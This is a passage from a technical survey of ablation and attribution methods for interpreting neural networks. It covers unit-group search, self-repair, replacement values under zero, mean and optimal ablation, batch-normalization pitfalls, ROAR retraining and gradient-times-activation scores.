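The only sure way to find the smallest necessary group is to test every possible group, and a layer of 512 units has 2^512 of them, or about 10^154. Better algorithms probably can't avoid this difficulty in general. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma, 2020) proves that it is PSPACE-hard to find the neurons that are vital to a circuit's behaviour, and also to find a smallest set that can produce the behaviour by itself. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. The proof concerns the worst case over all circuits, so a particular image classifier may be easier to analyse.

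Greedy search, which removes the most damaging unit at each step, is the usual compromise. To remove ten of 256 units, it needs 2,515 tests, compared with about 2.8 × 10^17 possible groups of ten. But it can miss a group whose members are harmless to remove individually. Suppose units a and b are duplicates, so removing either causes no loss but removing both causes a loss of 60 points. Removing c or d causes a loss of five points each. With two removals allowed, greedy search takes c and d, for a loss of ten points, and never tests a and b together. Greedy search can therefore show that a group is necessary, at least on the images tested, but failing to find one doesn't rule out a small necessary group.

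Beam search reduces the risk by keeping several promising groups at each step instead of one. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses it on a small language model to build groups of up to 50 neurons that support the prediction of a particular next word. With 20 neurons, 14 of 16 groups reproduced at least 95% of the word's original probability by themselves, but removing the group cut the probability to a fifth or less of its original value in only 11 cases. At least three groups were therefore sufficient but not necessary by that standard, which the paper interprets as a sign of redundant pathways. Beam search would still overlook a and b in the example above if enough other units each caused slight harm when removed alone.

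For a very small group, an experimenter can test every subset. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did so for six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Although this is a language model and not an image classifier, the result is an unusually complete map of redundancy. The six neurons, each in a different layer, help the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six from the otherwise intact model greatly changed its predictions, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing.

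To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues first silenced nearly all the other neurons of the same kind in those layers, leaving four that are active on most text. They then tested all 64 combinations of the six on 100 pieces of text. They measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions are unchanged and grows as they move further from the originals.

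| Neurons removed | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest (in layer 14) and one in layer 5 | 0.65 |
| Those two and one in layer 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing any single neuron has little effect, even if it is the strongest. Yet the strongest neuron alone can preserve most of the group's function, since removing the other five produces a divergence of only 0.68. Removing the strongest neuron and its partner in layer 5 together raises the divergence by 0.59, while the rises from removing each one separately add up to at most about 0.02, so the interaction is roughly +0.57. The map also shows that whether a group counts as necessary depends on the tolerance. Elsewhere in the study, Shilov and colleagues call a group necessary only if removing it produces a divergence of at least 0.7. The pair falls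 just short of that threshold, and the trio easily exceeds it.

They describe the arrangement as "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. Not every group in the network resembles Circuit A. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other neurons could not replace it.

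Testing the removal of every subset of units is impractical for most groups of interest. The twenty ski-resort units have 1,048,576 subsets, and experimenters would have to run the test images through the network for each one. They can instead sample subsets and average each unit's effect over them, which is the idea behind the Shapley value.

### Compensation by later layers

In Circuit A, the surviving unit was already active and doesn't change when the other one is removed. But units in later layers receive different input after an ablation, and may respond in a way that offsets the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied it in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* by replacing the output of single attention heads, the components that move information between words, with output from other text. In several models, later layers partly made up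 for the loss. How much they made up for varied between heads, and Rushing and Nanda describe the process as imperfect and noisy.

Some of this compensation is a by-product of layer normalization, which many modern networks use to rescale a layer's activity to a standard overall size. In a simplified version, a layer with outputs of 3 and 4 has size 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²), so normalization turns them into 0.6 and 0.8. If an experimenter removes the 4, the size is 3 and the remaining output becomes 1. That output has grown by two thirds, although no other unit has taken on the removed unit's function.

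VGG-16 has no normalization step, but vision transformers do. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) never lets the normalization divide by less than it would in the intact model when removing parts of the image classifier DeiT-III, so the surviving parts can't gain strength just because others are missing.

Compensation can also come from components that normally work against the output. Suppose one component adds 5 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 2. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites an example from a language-model circuit that completes sentences with the right name. When researchers ablated the heads that supply the name, a backup head became active and the heads that oppose the name weakened.

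The same review of earlier work mentions that backups can be found by removing the main components first, then looking for others whose removal now does more harm than before. For two units a and b, this increase in harm is the interaction I(a, b). It equals the harm from removing b after a, D({a, b}) − D({a}), minus the harm from removing b alone, D({b}).

If later layers adjust so that a network still recognises bedrooms after a unit is ablated, the null result correctly shows that the unit isn't necessary to that network, but the unit may still have contributed in the intact network. This adjustment, called self-repair, happens while the network processes a single image and changes none of its weights, unlike recovery through retraining. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair can hide the effect of components that other measures identify as critical.

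### Removing groups in vision transformers

Most of the classic ablation studies used convolutional networks, but many image classifiers are now vision transformers. These divide an image into patches and process them in a series of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which exchange information between patches, and a small fully connected network. The block adds its results to a running total that passes to the next block. Much of this total survives when one block's contribution is missing, so we might expect these networks to tolerate small removals well.

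How well a network tolerates the removal of units depends on its training. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose one unit to remove from each layer's fully connected network. They went through the layers in order, each time adding the unit that most increased a joint attribution score for the units chosen so far. Zeroing the chosen units reduced accuracy by 2.4% in ViT-B-16, which has 12 layers, and by 26.5% in MAE-B-16, which has an almost identical structure but first learned from images without labels. Zeroing the most active unit in each layer instead did not reduce accuracy in ViT-B-16 and reduced it by 2.8% in MAE-B-16, so high activity was a poor guide to importance.

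Wang and colleagues chose these units separately for each image, so the losses apply to the labels of single images and don't identify a group that a class needs. In a separate test, they used 80% of the images to find the units selected most often for each class. On the other 20%, they kept those units and zeroed a random share of the rest. Accuracy held up well even when they zeroed much of the rest, and they concluded that most units in these networks are redundant. However, removing redundant units would have the same effect in this test as removing unused ones, because Wang and colleagues kept the important units throughout.

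*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports larger losses from removing circuits, which are groups of connected units that its method links to visual concepts. Removing these circuits from transformer-based models lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for random groups of the same size. The study used class scores to measure the effect in convolutional networks, but used accuracy for transformer-based models because layer normalization can mask changes in class scores.

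*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) tests sufficiency for whole classes. It finds that a vision transformer can keep near-perfect accuracy on a class with fewer than 10% of the connections between its components. The strongest competing method needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. The size of a sufficient group therefore depends partly on the search method, and the smallest group found so far gives only an upper limit on the minimum size needed.

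Zhang looked for the parts of DeiT-III that are enough to reproduce its yes-or-no decisions about each of 100 ImageNet classes when every other part is held at its average. Reproducing the decisions for one class took about 15% of the model's 74,160 parts on average, or about 11,000. That is a much larger share than the twenty units of VGG-16, but the comparison is loose because Zhang's groups span the whole network, while the layers below the twenty units were left intact.

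To check whether the classes depend on these groups, Zhang deleted 70% of the model's weights and then restored some of them. Restoring weights in a class's group undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere. This is good evidence that the class relies on its group, but it doesn't test necessity, which would require removing the group from the intact model.

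*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of interactions. MambaVision combines attention with Mamba, another method of passing information between patches. Kousar and Zia removed whole attention or Mamba blocks, so their results don't directly apply to single units. In the smallest model, removing the six attention blocks one at a time caused drops that added up to about 3 points, but removing all six together caused a drop of 20.6 points. For the six Mamba blocks, the individual drops added up to about 1 point, and the joint drop was 3.9. Across three model sizes, the joint drop was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the individual drops.

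They also tested all 66 pairs of blocks in the smallest model. Nine pairs had a clear interaction, and in all nine, removing both blocks reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each one alone. (Kousar and Zia write these interactions as negative numbers because they count a loss of accuracy as negative.) Seven of the nine pairs were direct neighbours. All nine consisted of two blocks of the same kind, although 36 of the 66 pairs tested were mixed, so redundancy seems to lie mainly between blocks that do similar work.

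Kousar and Zia then tested whether any two disturbances of that size would have compounded in the same way. They disturbed the same blocks by the same amount but scrambled the content, using the same scrambling for related blocks so that their disturbances still lined up. Disturbing all six attention blocks this way caused a loss of 7.8 points, compared with 20.6 for the real removals, so most of the joint loss depended on what the blocks had computed. But in three of the four pairs with the strongest interactions, the scrambled disturbances interacted about as strongly as the real removals. A positive interaction between two components can therefore arise because two large disturbances at once disrupt the network badly, even if the components don't carry the same information.

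## What replaces a removed unit, and the problem of distribution shift

An ablated unit still sends a number, usually zero, to the next layer. Accuracy can therefore fall both because the network has lost the information the unit carried about the image and because its later layers are processing a pattern of activity that may never have occurred in training. The second cause is a form of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a network learned from and the data it later receives. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. In spoofing, the inserted value makes the network treat the image as if it were a different one, or in a way it never treated any training image.

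A unit can seem essential to a class even if it carries no information. Suppose a unit outputs u = 5 on every image. On images of one class, the score for that class is 3 and the score for a rival class is max(0, 4 − u). With the unit intact, the rival scores 0 and the classifier is correct. Setting u to 0 raises the rival's score to 4, so the classifier gets these images wrong.

| Unit's output | Score of the true class | Score of the rival | Label |
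|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (intact) | 3 | 0 | right |
| 0 (ablated to zero) | 3 | 4 | wrong |
| 5 (ablated to its mean) | 3 | 0 | right |

Ablating the unit to zero makes the network mislabel every picture of the class, while ablating it to its mean changes nothing. The network needs a number above 1 from this unit, but the unit's output is constant, so it carries no information about the picture. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) shrinks networks by removing such units, which can be done without loss of accuracy if their constant output is added into the next layer's biases. The failure under zero ablation is therefore real, but it does not show that the unit detects anything in the picture.

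Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found a similar effect in real image models. Besides the tokens that represent patches of the image, these models have four extra tokens called registers, which take over some of the computation about the whole image. Parodi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's output to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then replaced the registers throughout the network. Each token is a list of several hundred numbers, so this removed much more than a single unit.

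| What replaced the registers | Accuracy, DINOv2 with registers | Accuracy, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zero | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Their mean | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

All four replacements remove what the registers contained about the particular image, but only replacing them with zeros did serious damage. Almost all of the 36.6 points that DINOv3 lost with zeros therefore came from the zeros themselves rather than the loss of that information. Mean replacement can also reveal when a model does depend on the information removed. When Parodi and colleagues applied it to the token that summarises the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeros and equal to chance for 1,000 classes.

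### Choosing a replacement value

The simplest replacement for a unit's output is zero. A ReLU unit often outputs zero anyway, because it does so whenever its input is negative. But if a unit is always active, like the one in the example, later layers never normally receive zero from it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, separates a component's output into its mean and its variation around the mean. Setting the output to zero removes both, while setting it to the mean removes only the variation.

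If a unit's mean activation is close to zero, zero ablation and mean ablation should agree. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared them in seven language models. In five models with average activity very close to zero, the accuracy drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero.

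Replacing a unit's output with its mean preserves the average input to the next layer. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) relies on this to make trained networks smaller, folding the means of the removed neurons into the next layer's biases. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives conditions under which the mean is the best possible constant. Suppose that replacing the unit's output a_i on image i with a constant c raises the loss by about

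½h(a_i − c)²,

where h is the same for every image. The average increase is then smallest when c is the mean of the a_i, and what remains is ½h times the variance of the unit's output. The formula assumes that a tiny change in the unit's output would leave the loss on each image almost unchanged, which is roughly true of a well-trained network. It is an approximation for small changes, though, and ablation often makes large ones. The mean can also be a value that the unit never produces. A unit that outputs 0 on half of all images and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5.

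Resample ablation avoids impossible values by replacing the unit's output with its output on another image, chosen at random. The new value is normal for the unit but may not fit the rest of the network's activity. For example, the bed unit might be strongly active on a picture of a runway while every other unit responds to the runway. Resampling also changes the unit's output more than mean ablation does. If the output has variance σ², the average squared change is σ² when it is replaced with the mean and 2σ² when it is replaced with an independent value, so the typical change is √2 times as large. Kousar and Zia compared the two methods on the 12 blocks of their smallest MambaVision model. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven blocks and significantly less in none, although both methods ranked the blocks in nearly the same order.

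Some researchers add random noise to a unit's output instead of replacing it. Morcos and colleagues did this to all units at once, scaling the noise to each unit's variance, to test how much a network relies on random directions. But the noisy output still depends on the image, so Li and Janson consider adding noise only a partial ablation. A small drop in performance might mean that enough of the signal survived. Parodi and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the registers entirely with noise.

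Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, is to search for the constant that does the least harm. Write M(x) for the intact network's output on image x, and M(x; a) for its output when the component is fixed at a. The optimal constant is

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x; a), M(x))],

where L measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's and E averages over images. No other replacement that is independent of the image can have a lower average loss. A randomly drawn replacement gives an average of the losses for many constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Because a* already removes all the information the component carried about the image, any further loss under zero, the mean or resampling must come from the inserted value.

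Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They tested the method on the attention heads and fully connected blocks of GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences that the model must complete with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. So for a typical component, almost nine tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing. Even the optimal constant may cause some spoofing, so the remaining loss is an upper limit on the effect of deletion.

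Optimal ablation needs care when the question is about a single class. If an experimenter chooses the constant using only pictures of bedrooms, the best constant may be one that makes the network favour "bedroom" whatever the picture contains. The class accuracy drop would then be close to zero or even negative, although the network had become worse at telling bedrooms from other rooms. Choosing the constant on images from all classes avoids most of this problem. (Integrated gradients, an attribution method, require a similar choice of reference input.)

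### When the mean does more damage than zero

Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Fixing the maps at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their mean, which they calculated separately for each position in the map. The opposite would seem likely, and *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* predicts that the mean will change the loss less than zero.

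Fixing a unit at zero or at its mean removes the same information, so the extra damage from using the mean must come from the mean values themselves. Morcos and colleagues don't explain it, but one possibility is that many ReLU units output zero on most images. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 1. Setting it to zero leaves its output unchanged on 90% of images, while setting it to 1 changes it on all of them. The average squared change is still smaller for the mean (9 compared with 10), so the formula for small changes would predict less damage from the mean. When hundreds of such units are fixed at their means, later layers receive weak signals from all of them at once, a pattern that no photograph produces.

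This result shows that the mean can't be assumed to be a safer replacement than zero without testing. It doesn't establish that zero generally does less damage, because it comes from removing many feature maps in networks trained on one small dataset. It does support Morcos and colleagues' use of zero in those networks, since the constant that does less damage gives a better estimate of the information lost.

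If many units are usually inactive, a unit's most common value might be a better replacement than its mean. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) tested this method, called peak ablation, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They sort a neuron's outputs into narrow bins and replace its output with the midpoint of the fullest bin. Their neurons are the individual numbers that attention heads produce before the layer's final weights combine them. They ablated a random half of these neurons in a vision transformer that had 80.3% accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

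| Replacement value | Accuracy with half the neurons ablated |
|---|---|
| Most common value | 47.7% |
| Mean | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.7% |
| Value on an image of random pixels | 39.3% |

The differences between the first three rows are not statistically significant. Most attention neurons have outputs spread evenly around zero, so the most common value, the mean and zero are often nearly equal. These neurons also have no ReLU, so the result is weak evidence about the units that Morcos and colleagues studied. The last row is a poor test of resampling, because random pixels are unfamiliar input and may produce values that no photograph would. Peak ablation, which uses the most common value, did slightly better in the language model Mistral 7B, keeping 51.3% accuracy compared with 49.7% for the mean and 48.0% for zero. But no method was best in every model that Pochinkov and colleagues tested.

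The most extensive recent comparison of zero and the mean as replacement values also concerns language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected groups of components that seemed important for each of six tasks in five models, and removed the groups by both methods. The accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for groups of attention heads and whole fully connected blocks. For groups of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the study selected them, and it was higher for smaller groups chosen more strictly. The study's overall conclusions were the same under both methods.

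Individual results varied more with the replacement value. The study measures a group's necessity as the accuracy lost by removing it, minus the accuracy lost by removing a random group, divided by the intact model's accuracy. For one type of neuron group in two Llama models, necessity was 0.48 and 0.49 when the neurons were set to zero, but 0.39 and 0.36 when they were set to the mean. A group could therefore meet a fixed threshold for necessity with one replacement value and miss it with the other, even if the two methods agree well on average.

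### Zeroed weights and batch normalization

Sometimes an experimenter who means to set a unit to zero actually sets it to something else. This can happen when the experimenter zeroes a filter's weights and batch normalization follows the filter. For a filter output x, batch normalization computes

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of x recorded during training, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zeroing the filter's weights and bias makes x zero, but the output is then

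y = β − γμ/√(σ² + ε).

For example, if μ = −2, σ² = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the output is about 2.5. A ReLU leaves this value unchanged, so the next layer receives about 2.5 from the supposedly silent unit on every image.

Setting a unit's batch normalization scale γ to zero doesn't silence the unit. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) notes that the output is then the constant β, which has to be passed on to the next layer when the unit is deleted. To make the output zero, the experimenter must set both γ and β to zero or fix the output directly, as Morcos and colleagues did. *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) uses separate experiments for zeroing only the filter weights and for zeroing the scale and shift as well.

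The problem may affect some of the evidence about single units. Zhou and colleagues describe ablation as zeroing a unit's incoming weights and bias, which sets its output to zero in a plain AlexNet. The standard ResNet18 has batch normalization after every convolution, so the same procedure would fix each unit at an arbitrary constant instead, though it would still remove all the information in the unit.

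Batch normalization can also make large removals look worse than they are, because it keeps using the old values of μ and σ². Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, studied networks after deleting most of their weights, starting with the smallest. With fewer weights, a layer's outputs vary less from image to image, but normalization still divides them by the original standard deviation. This loss accumulates, so if each layer keeps 90% of the variance, only about 7% is left after 25 layers. One small network with 90% of its weights deleted gave more than 99.4% of all images the same label.

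Saikumar and Varghese then recalculated μ and σ² by running about 6,400 training images through the damaged network, without changing the remaining weights. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-152 that had lost 80% of its weights from 0.9% to 68.2%. In ResNeXt-101, accuracy rose from under 4.1% to 78.9%. New normalization constants can't restore lost information, so the remaining weights must have kept most of what the network needed. Saikumar and Varghese deleted small weights throughout the network rather than whole units, so the recovery after ablating important units might be much smaller. But anyone who removes many units from a network with batch normalization can run the same check with little compute.

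### Retraining on images with missing pixels

A network can also learn to cope with the replacement value if researchers retrain it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test attribution methods that rank an image's pixels by importance. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The new network has seen the average colour in many places during training, so it can learn that those areas contain no information. If accuracy still falls, the likely reason is the loss of the original pixels.

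Retraining greatly increased accuracy. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels in each picture were replaced, the original network scored 0.5%, while networks trained on such pictures scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to recover about 63 of the 76 percentage points that the original network had lost.

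*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes ROAR as one of the more defensible tests because it controls for distribution shift, but notes that the computation required has limited it to small-scale use. Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 altered datasets and train five networks on each.

The main objection, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is a different network. It may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored, so the 63 points don't measure how much of the original loss was due to distribution shift. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) argues that retraining tests what the data contain rather than what a model uses, which is what attribution describes. If an attribution method correctly identifies the pixels a model relies on,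 but other pixels contain the same information, the retrained network will still classify accurately and the method will score poorly.

An artificial test by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference, although they draw another lesson from it. Each example in their dataset has 16 features, only four of which depend on the class. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began to remove the informative features. They concluded that testing without retraining wrongly makes useless features look important.

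But all 16 features also contain a shared source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" ones to cancel the noise in the other four. Removing the 12 leaves that noise in place and accuracy falls, so the original model did rely on them. A retrained model can cancel most of the noise by combining the four informative features differently. Because ROAR retrains the model, it correctly shows that the task can be done without the 12 features, but wrongly suggests that the original model didn't use them. The same problem arises when researchers retrain a network after removing units.

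Cai and colleagues suggest a compromise that stays closer to the original network. They keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the others, and briefly retrain only the final classification layer. The earlier layers can't learn to detect anything new, although the final layer can still learn to use what they detect differently.

### Controls for ablation experiments

The most common control is to remove a random set of units of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also matches the types of component, so it compares a group of three attention heads and two fully connected blocks with a random group of the same make-up. If removing the chosen group does much more damage than removing the random one, the number of units removed can't fully explain the difference. But removing two groups of the same size can disturb the network by very different amounts. A random group may consist mostly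 of nearly inactive units, and setting those to zero changes little. This weakens the comparison with random groups in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, where the chosen units may simply have been more active.

Kousar and Zia's scrambled disturbances avoid this problem because they are the same size as the real ones. They are made by taking the change that mean replacement would make to a block's output and shuffling it among the output's channels. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled disturbances lowered it by almost exactly as much. The small drops from removing single blocks in that model are therefore poor evidence that the network depends on what those blocks compute. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, real and shuffled disturbances had clearly different effects in seven of the 12 layers.

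This control can be too harsh. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled disturbance lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real removal by only 1.4, possibly because shuffling puts large values into channels that normally have small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore also tested a version that leaves each value in its channel and flips the signs of a random half. A single random draw can also be misleading. In the first block of Swin-T, another vision transformer, the real removal lowered accuracy by 1.65 points more than the control in one draw, but by only 0.32 points more on average over ten draws.

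Testing several replacement values is easier, and it addresses spoofing more directly. If accuracy on a class collapses whether the replacement is zero, the mean or values from other photographs, the choice of value is probably not the cause. If the results differ, the smallest drop is the best estimate of the effect of losing the unit's information, as long as the replacement doesn't itself favour the class. Bau and colleagues used only zero in their ski-resort experiment. Zero is a normal value for the ReLU units of VGG-16, but testing the mean as well would make the result more convincing.

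Accuracy on other classes shows whether the removal disrupted the network generally. Removing the ski-resort units hardly changed overall accuracy, so general disruption can't explain why the network almost stopped recognising ski resorts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows why this check is needed. Removing the attention heads and blocks selected for a task greatly harmed performance on that task, but for one of the two selection methods, removing those selected for other tasks harmed it nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 points. For groups of neurons selected by the same method, the difference was 29.4 points.

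A loss of accuracy confined to one class can still be an effect of the replacement value. In the example of the unit that always outputs 5, setting the unit to zero raises the score of one rival class and might leave the labels of all other pictures unchanged. Comparing classes would then suggest that the unit has a specific role in recognising the affected class. Only a test with another replacement value, such as the mean, would show that the unit carries no information.

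## How attribution scores for hidden units are computed

Ablating units one at a time is slow. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, count 4,224 feature maps in the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and call testing the removal of each one "prohibitively costly". Attribution takes much less computation because it uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. One backward pass from a class score gives the derivative of that score with respect to every hidden unit. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the simplest gradient-based scores take one forward and one backward pass for each of 73,000 images, while the table of single ablations takes nearly 19 million classifications.

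Most attribution scores also have a sign, so they distinguish units that support a class from units that count against it. Attribution doesn't alter the network, and the simplest scores use only its activity on real images, so they avoid the distribution shift that ablation can cause. But the formulas differ in what they imply would happen without the unit, and some imply very little.

In the formulas below, a_j is the output of unit j on one image and s is the network's output for the class. If the unit is a feature map, its score is usually the sum of the scores at all its positions.

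Researchers have to choose which output s stands for. If it is the softmax probability, the gradient almost vanishes on images the network classifies confidently. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own class score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 99%. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) therefore uses the class score before softmax. It also subtracts the average score over all classes, because a unit that raises every class's score equally doesn't affect the label. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) sometimes uses the difference between two classes' scores, such as "sports car" minus "convertible". This difference is the most relevant to necessity, because removing a unit changes the label when it leaves another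 class with a higher score.

### Activity and sensitivity

The simplest score is the activation a_j. If it is zero, setting the unit to zero changes nothing for that image. If it is large, removing the unit changes the next layer's input a lot, but the activation doesn't show how later layers use that input. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that a ReLU unit's output is never negative, so activation can't show whether the unit raises or lowers the class score.

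Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues proposed, measures how later layers respond. It is the average derivative of the output with respect to the unit:

influence_j = E[∂s/∂a_j],

where E averages over a set of images that the researcher chooses. The set can be a single image, all the images of a class or the whole dataset. Leino and colleagues justify the formula by proving that it is the only one with certain properties. One is that in a linear model, the influence of an input must equal its coefficient. Another is that influence may depend only on how the network behaves on the chosen images, because its behaviour on other inputs is unpredictable.

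Influence is the rate at which the class score changes with a hidden unit's output, so it does not by itself give the amount the score changes when the unit is removed. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) explains this distinction as one between sensitivity, which is the change in output per unit of input, and attribution, which is in the same units as the output. Suppose two hidden units each have an influence of 2 and the class score is linear in both. If their outputs are 0.01 and 5, removing the first lowers the score by 0.02 and removing the second lowers it by 10.

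Influence can also be high for a unit that is inactive. Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, computed gradients for the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that classifies animals, using 10,000 images. The unit rankings had an average correlation of 0.817 between images of the same class, but only 0.076 between images of different classes. They also found that they could compute the gradients for a class from unrelated pictures. The gradient in a late layer therefore seems to depend mostly on the class rather than the picture. A snow unit could have a high influence on "ski resort" in a picture without snow, even though setting the unit to zero would change nothing.

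Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a unit outputs −1 and the network's final output equals the unit's output. The influence is +1, which suggests that the unit raises the output, but removing the unit would increase the output from −1 to 0. This example can't occur with a ReLU unit, because its output is never negative.

### Estimating removal from the gradient

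Multiplying the gradient by the activation turns the rate into an amount. To see why this estimates the effect of zero ablation, hold the other units in the layer fixed and treat the class score as a function s(a_j) of one unit's output. Taylor's theorem gives

s(0) = s(a_j) − a_j s′(a_j) + ½ a_j² s″(ξ),

where s′ and s″ are the first and second derivatives and ξ is some value between 0 and a_j. Dropping the last term and rearranging gives

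s(a_j) − s(0) ≈ a_j · ∂s/∂a_j.

Gradient times activation estimates how much the class score s drops when a unit's activation a_j is set to zero. If the activation is 3 and the gradient ∂s/∂a_j is 0.5, the estimated drop is 1.5. If the activation is instead replaced with a nonzero value r, such as the unit's mean activation, the estimate is (a_j − r) · ∂s/∂a_j.

In a ReLU network, the class score before softmax is a piecewise linear function of the unit's output a_j. The estimate is exact if zero and the actual value of a_j lie on the same linear segment. It can be inaccurate if later units switch on or off as a_j falls to zero.

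The same idea has a long history in pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. In 1989, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To avoid having to test every removal, they imagined a gate α that multiplies the unit's output, with α = 1 for the intact unit and α = 0 for a removed one, and used the derivative of the error E at α = 1:

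relevance_j ≈ −∂E/∂α = −a_j · ∂E/∂a_j.

This score is a unit's activation times the gradient of the error, rather than the gradient of the class score. The sign is reversed because a useful unit lowers the error.

Mozer and Smolensky also found that the choice of error measure affects relevance scores. They trained a small network with four on-off inputs, A to D, to switch on when A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, and another learned the all-off exception. With an error measure based on absolute differences, the average relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the usual squared error, the average was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, so the exception unit appeared slightly more relevant. This happened because the derivative of squared error approaches zero as the output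 approaches its target, and the network had learned the ordinary cases more precisely than the exception.

Molchanov and colleagues applied the Taylor estimate to whole feature maps in convolutional networks. They contrast it with Optimal Brain Damage (1990), which uses the second-order term and treats the first-order term as zero because the gradient of the loss is close to zero on average in a trained network. In their implementation, the second-order scores took 30 times as long to compute as the first-order scores. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the second-order approach also assumes a small change to the network, but setting an active unit to zero is often a large change. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) describes the first-order estimate as the most common way to approximate the change in loss. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance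 Estimation* (2026) cites several recent methods that use it.

A low pruning score can't be used directly as evidence that a class doesn't need a unit. Pruning aims to find units that are safe to remove, so the score usually measures a unit's effect on the loss over all classes. A unit that matters greatly to one class of 365 may therefore have a low score, just as ablating it may barely change overall accuracy.

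### Where the gradient misleads

Gradient times activation matches the effect of removing a single unit in both circuits introduced earlier. In Circuit A, which outputs min(1, a + b), both units output 1. Their sum is 2, so changing either unit slightly has no effect on the output, and both scores are 0. Removing either unit doesn't change the output either. In Circuit B, which outputs max(0, a + b − 1), the gradient is 1 for each unit and both scores are 1. Removing either unit lowers the output by 1.

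However, gradient times activation can be 0 for a unit that the output depends on entirely. For example, a circuit might have a single unit with activation a and output min(1, 2a). When a = 1, the output is at its maximum and the gradient is 0, so gradient times activation is 0. But removing the unit lowers the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation, because the activation is already high enough that a small change doesn't affect the output.

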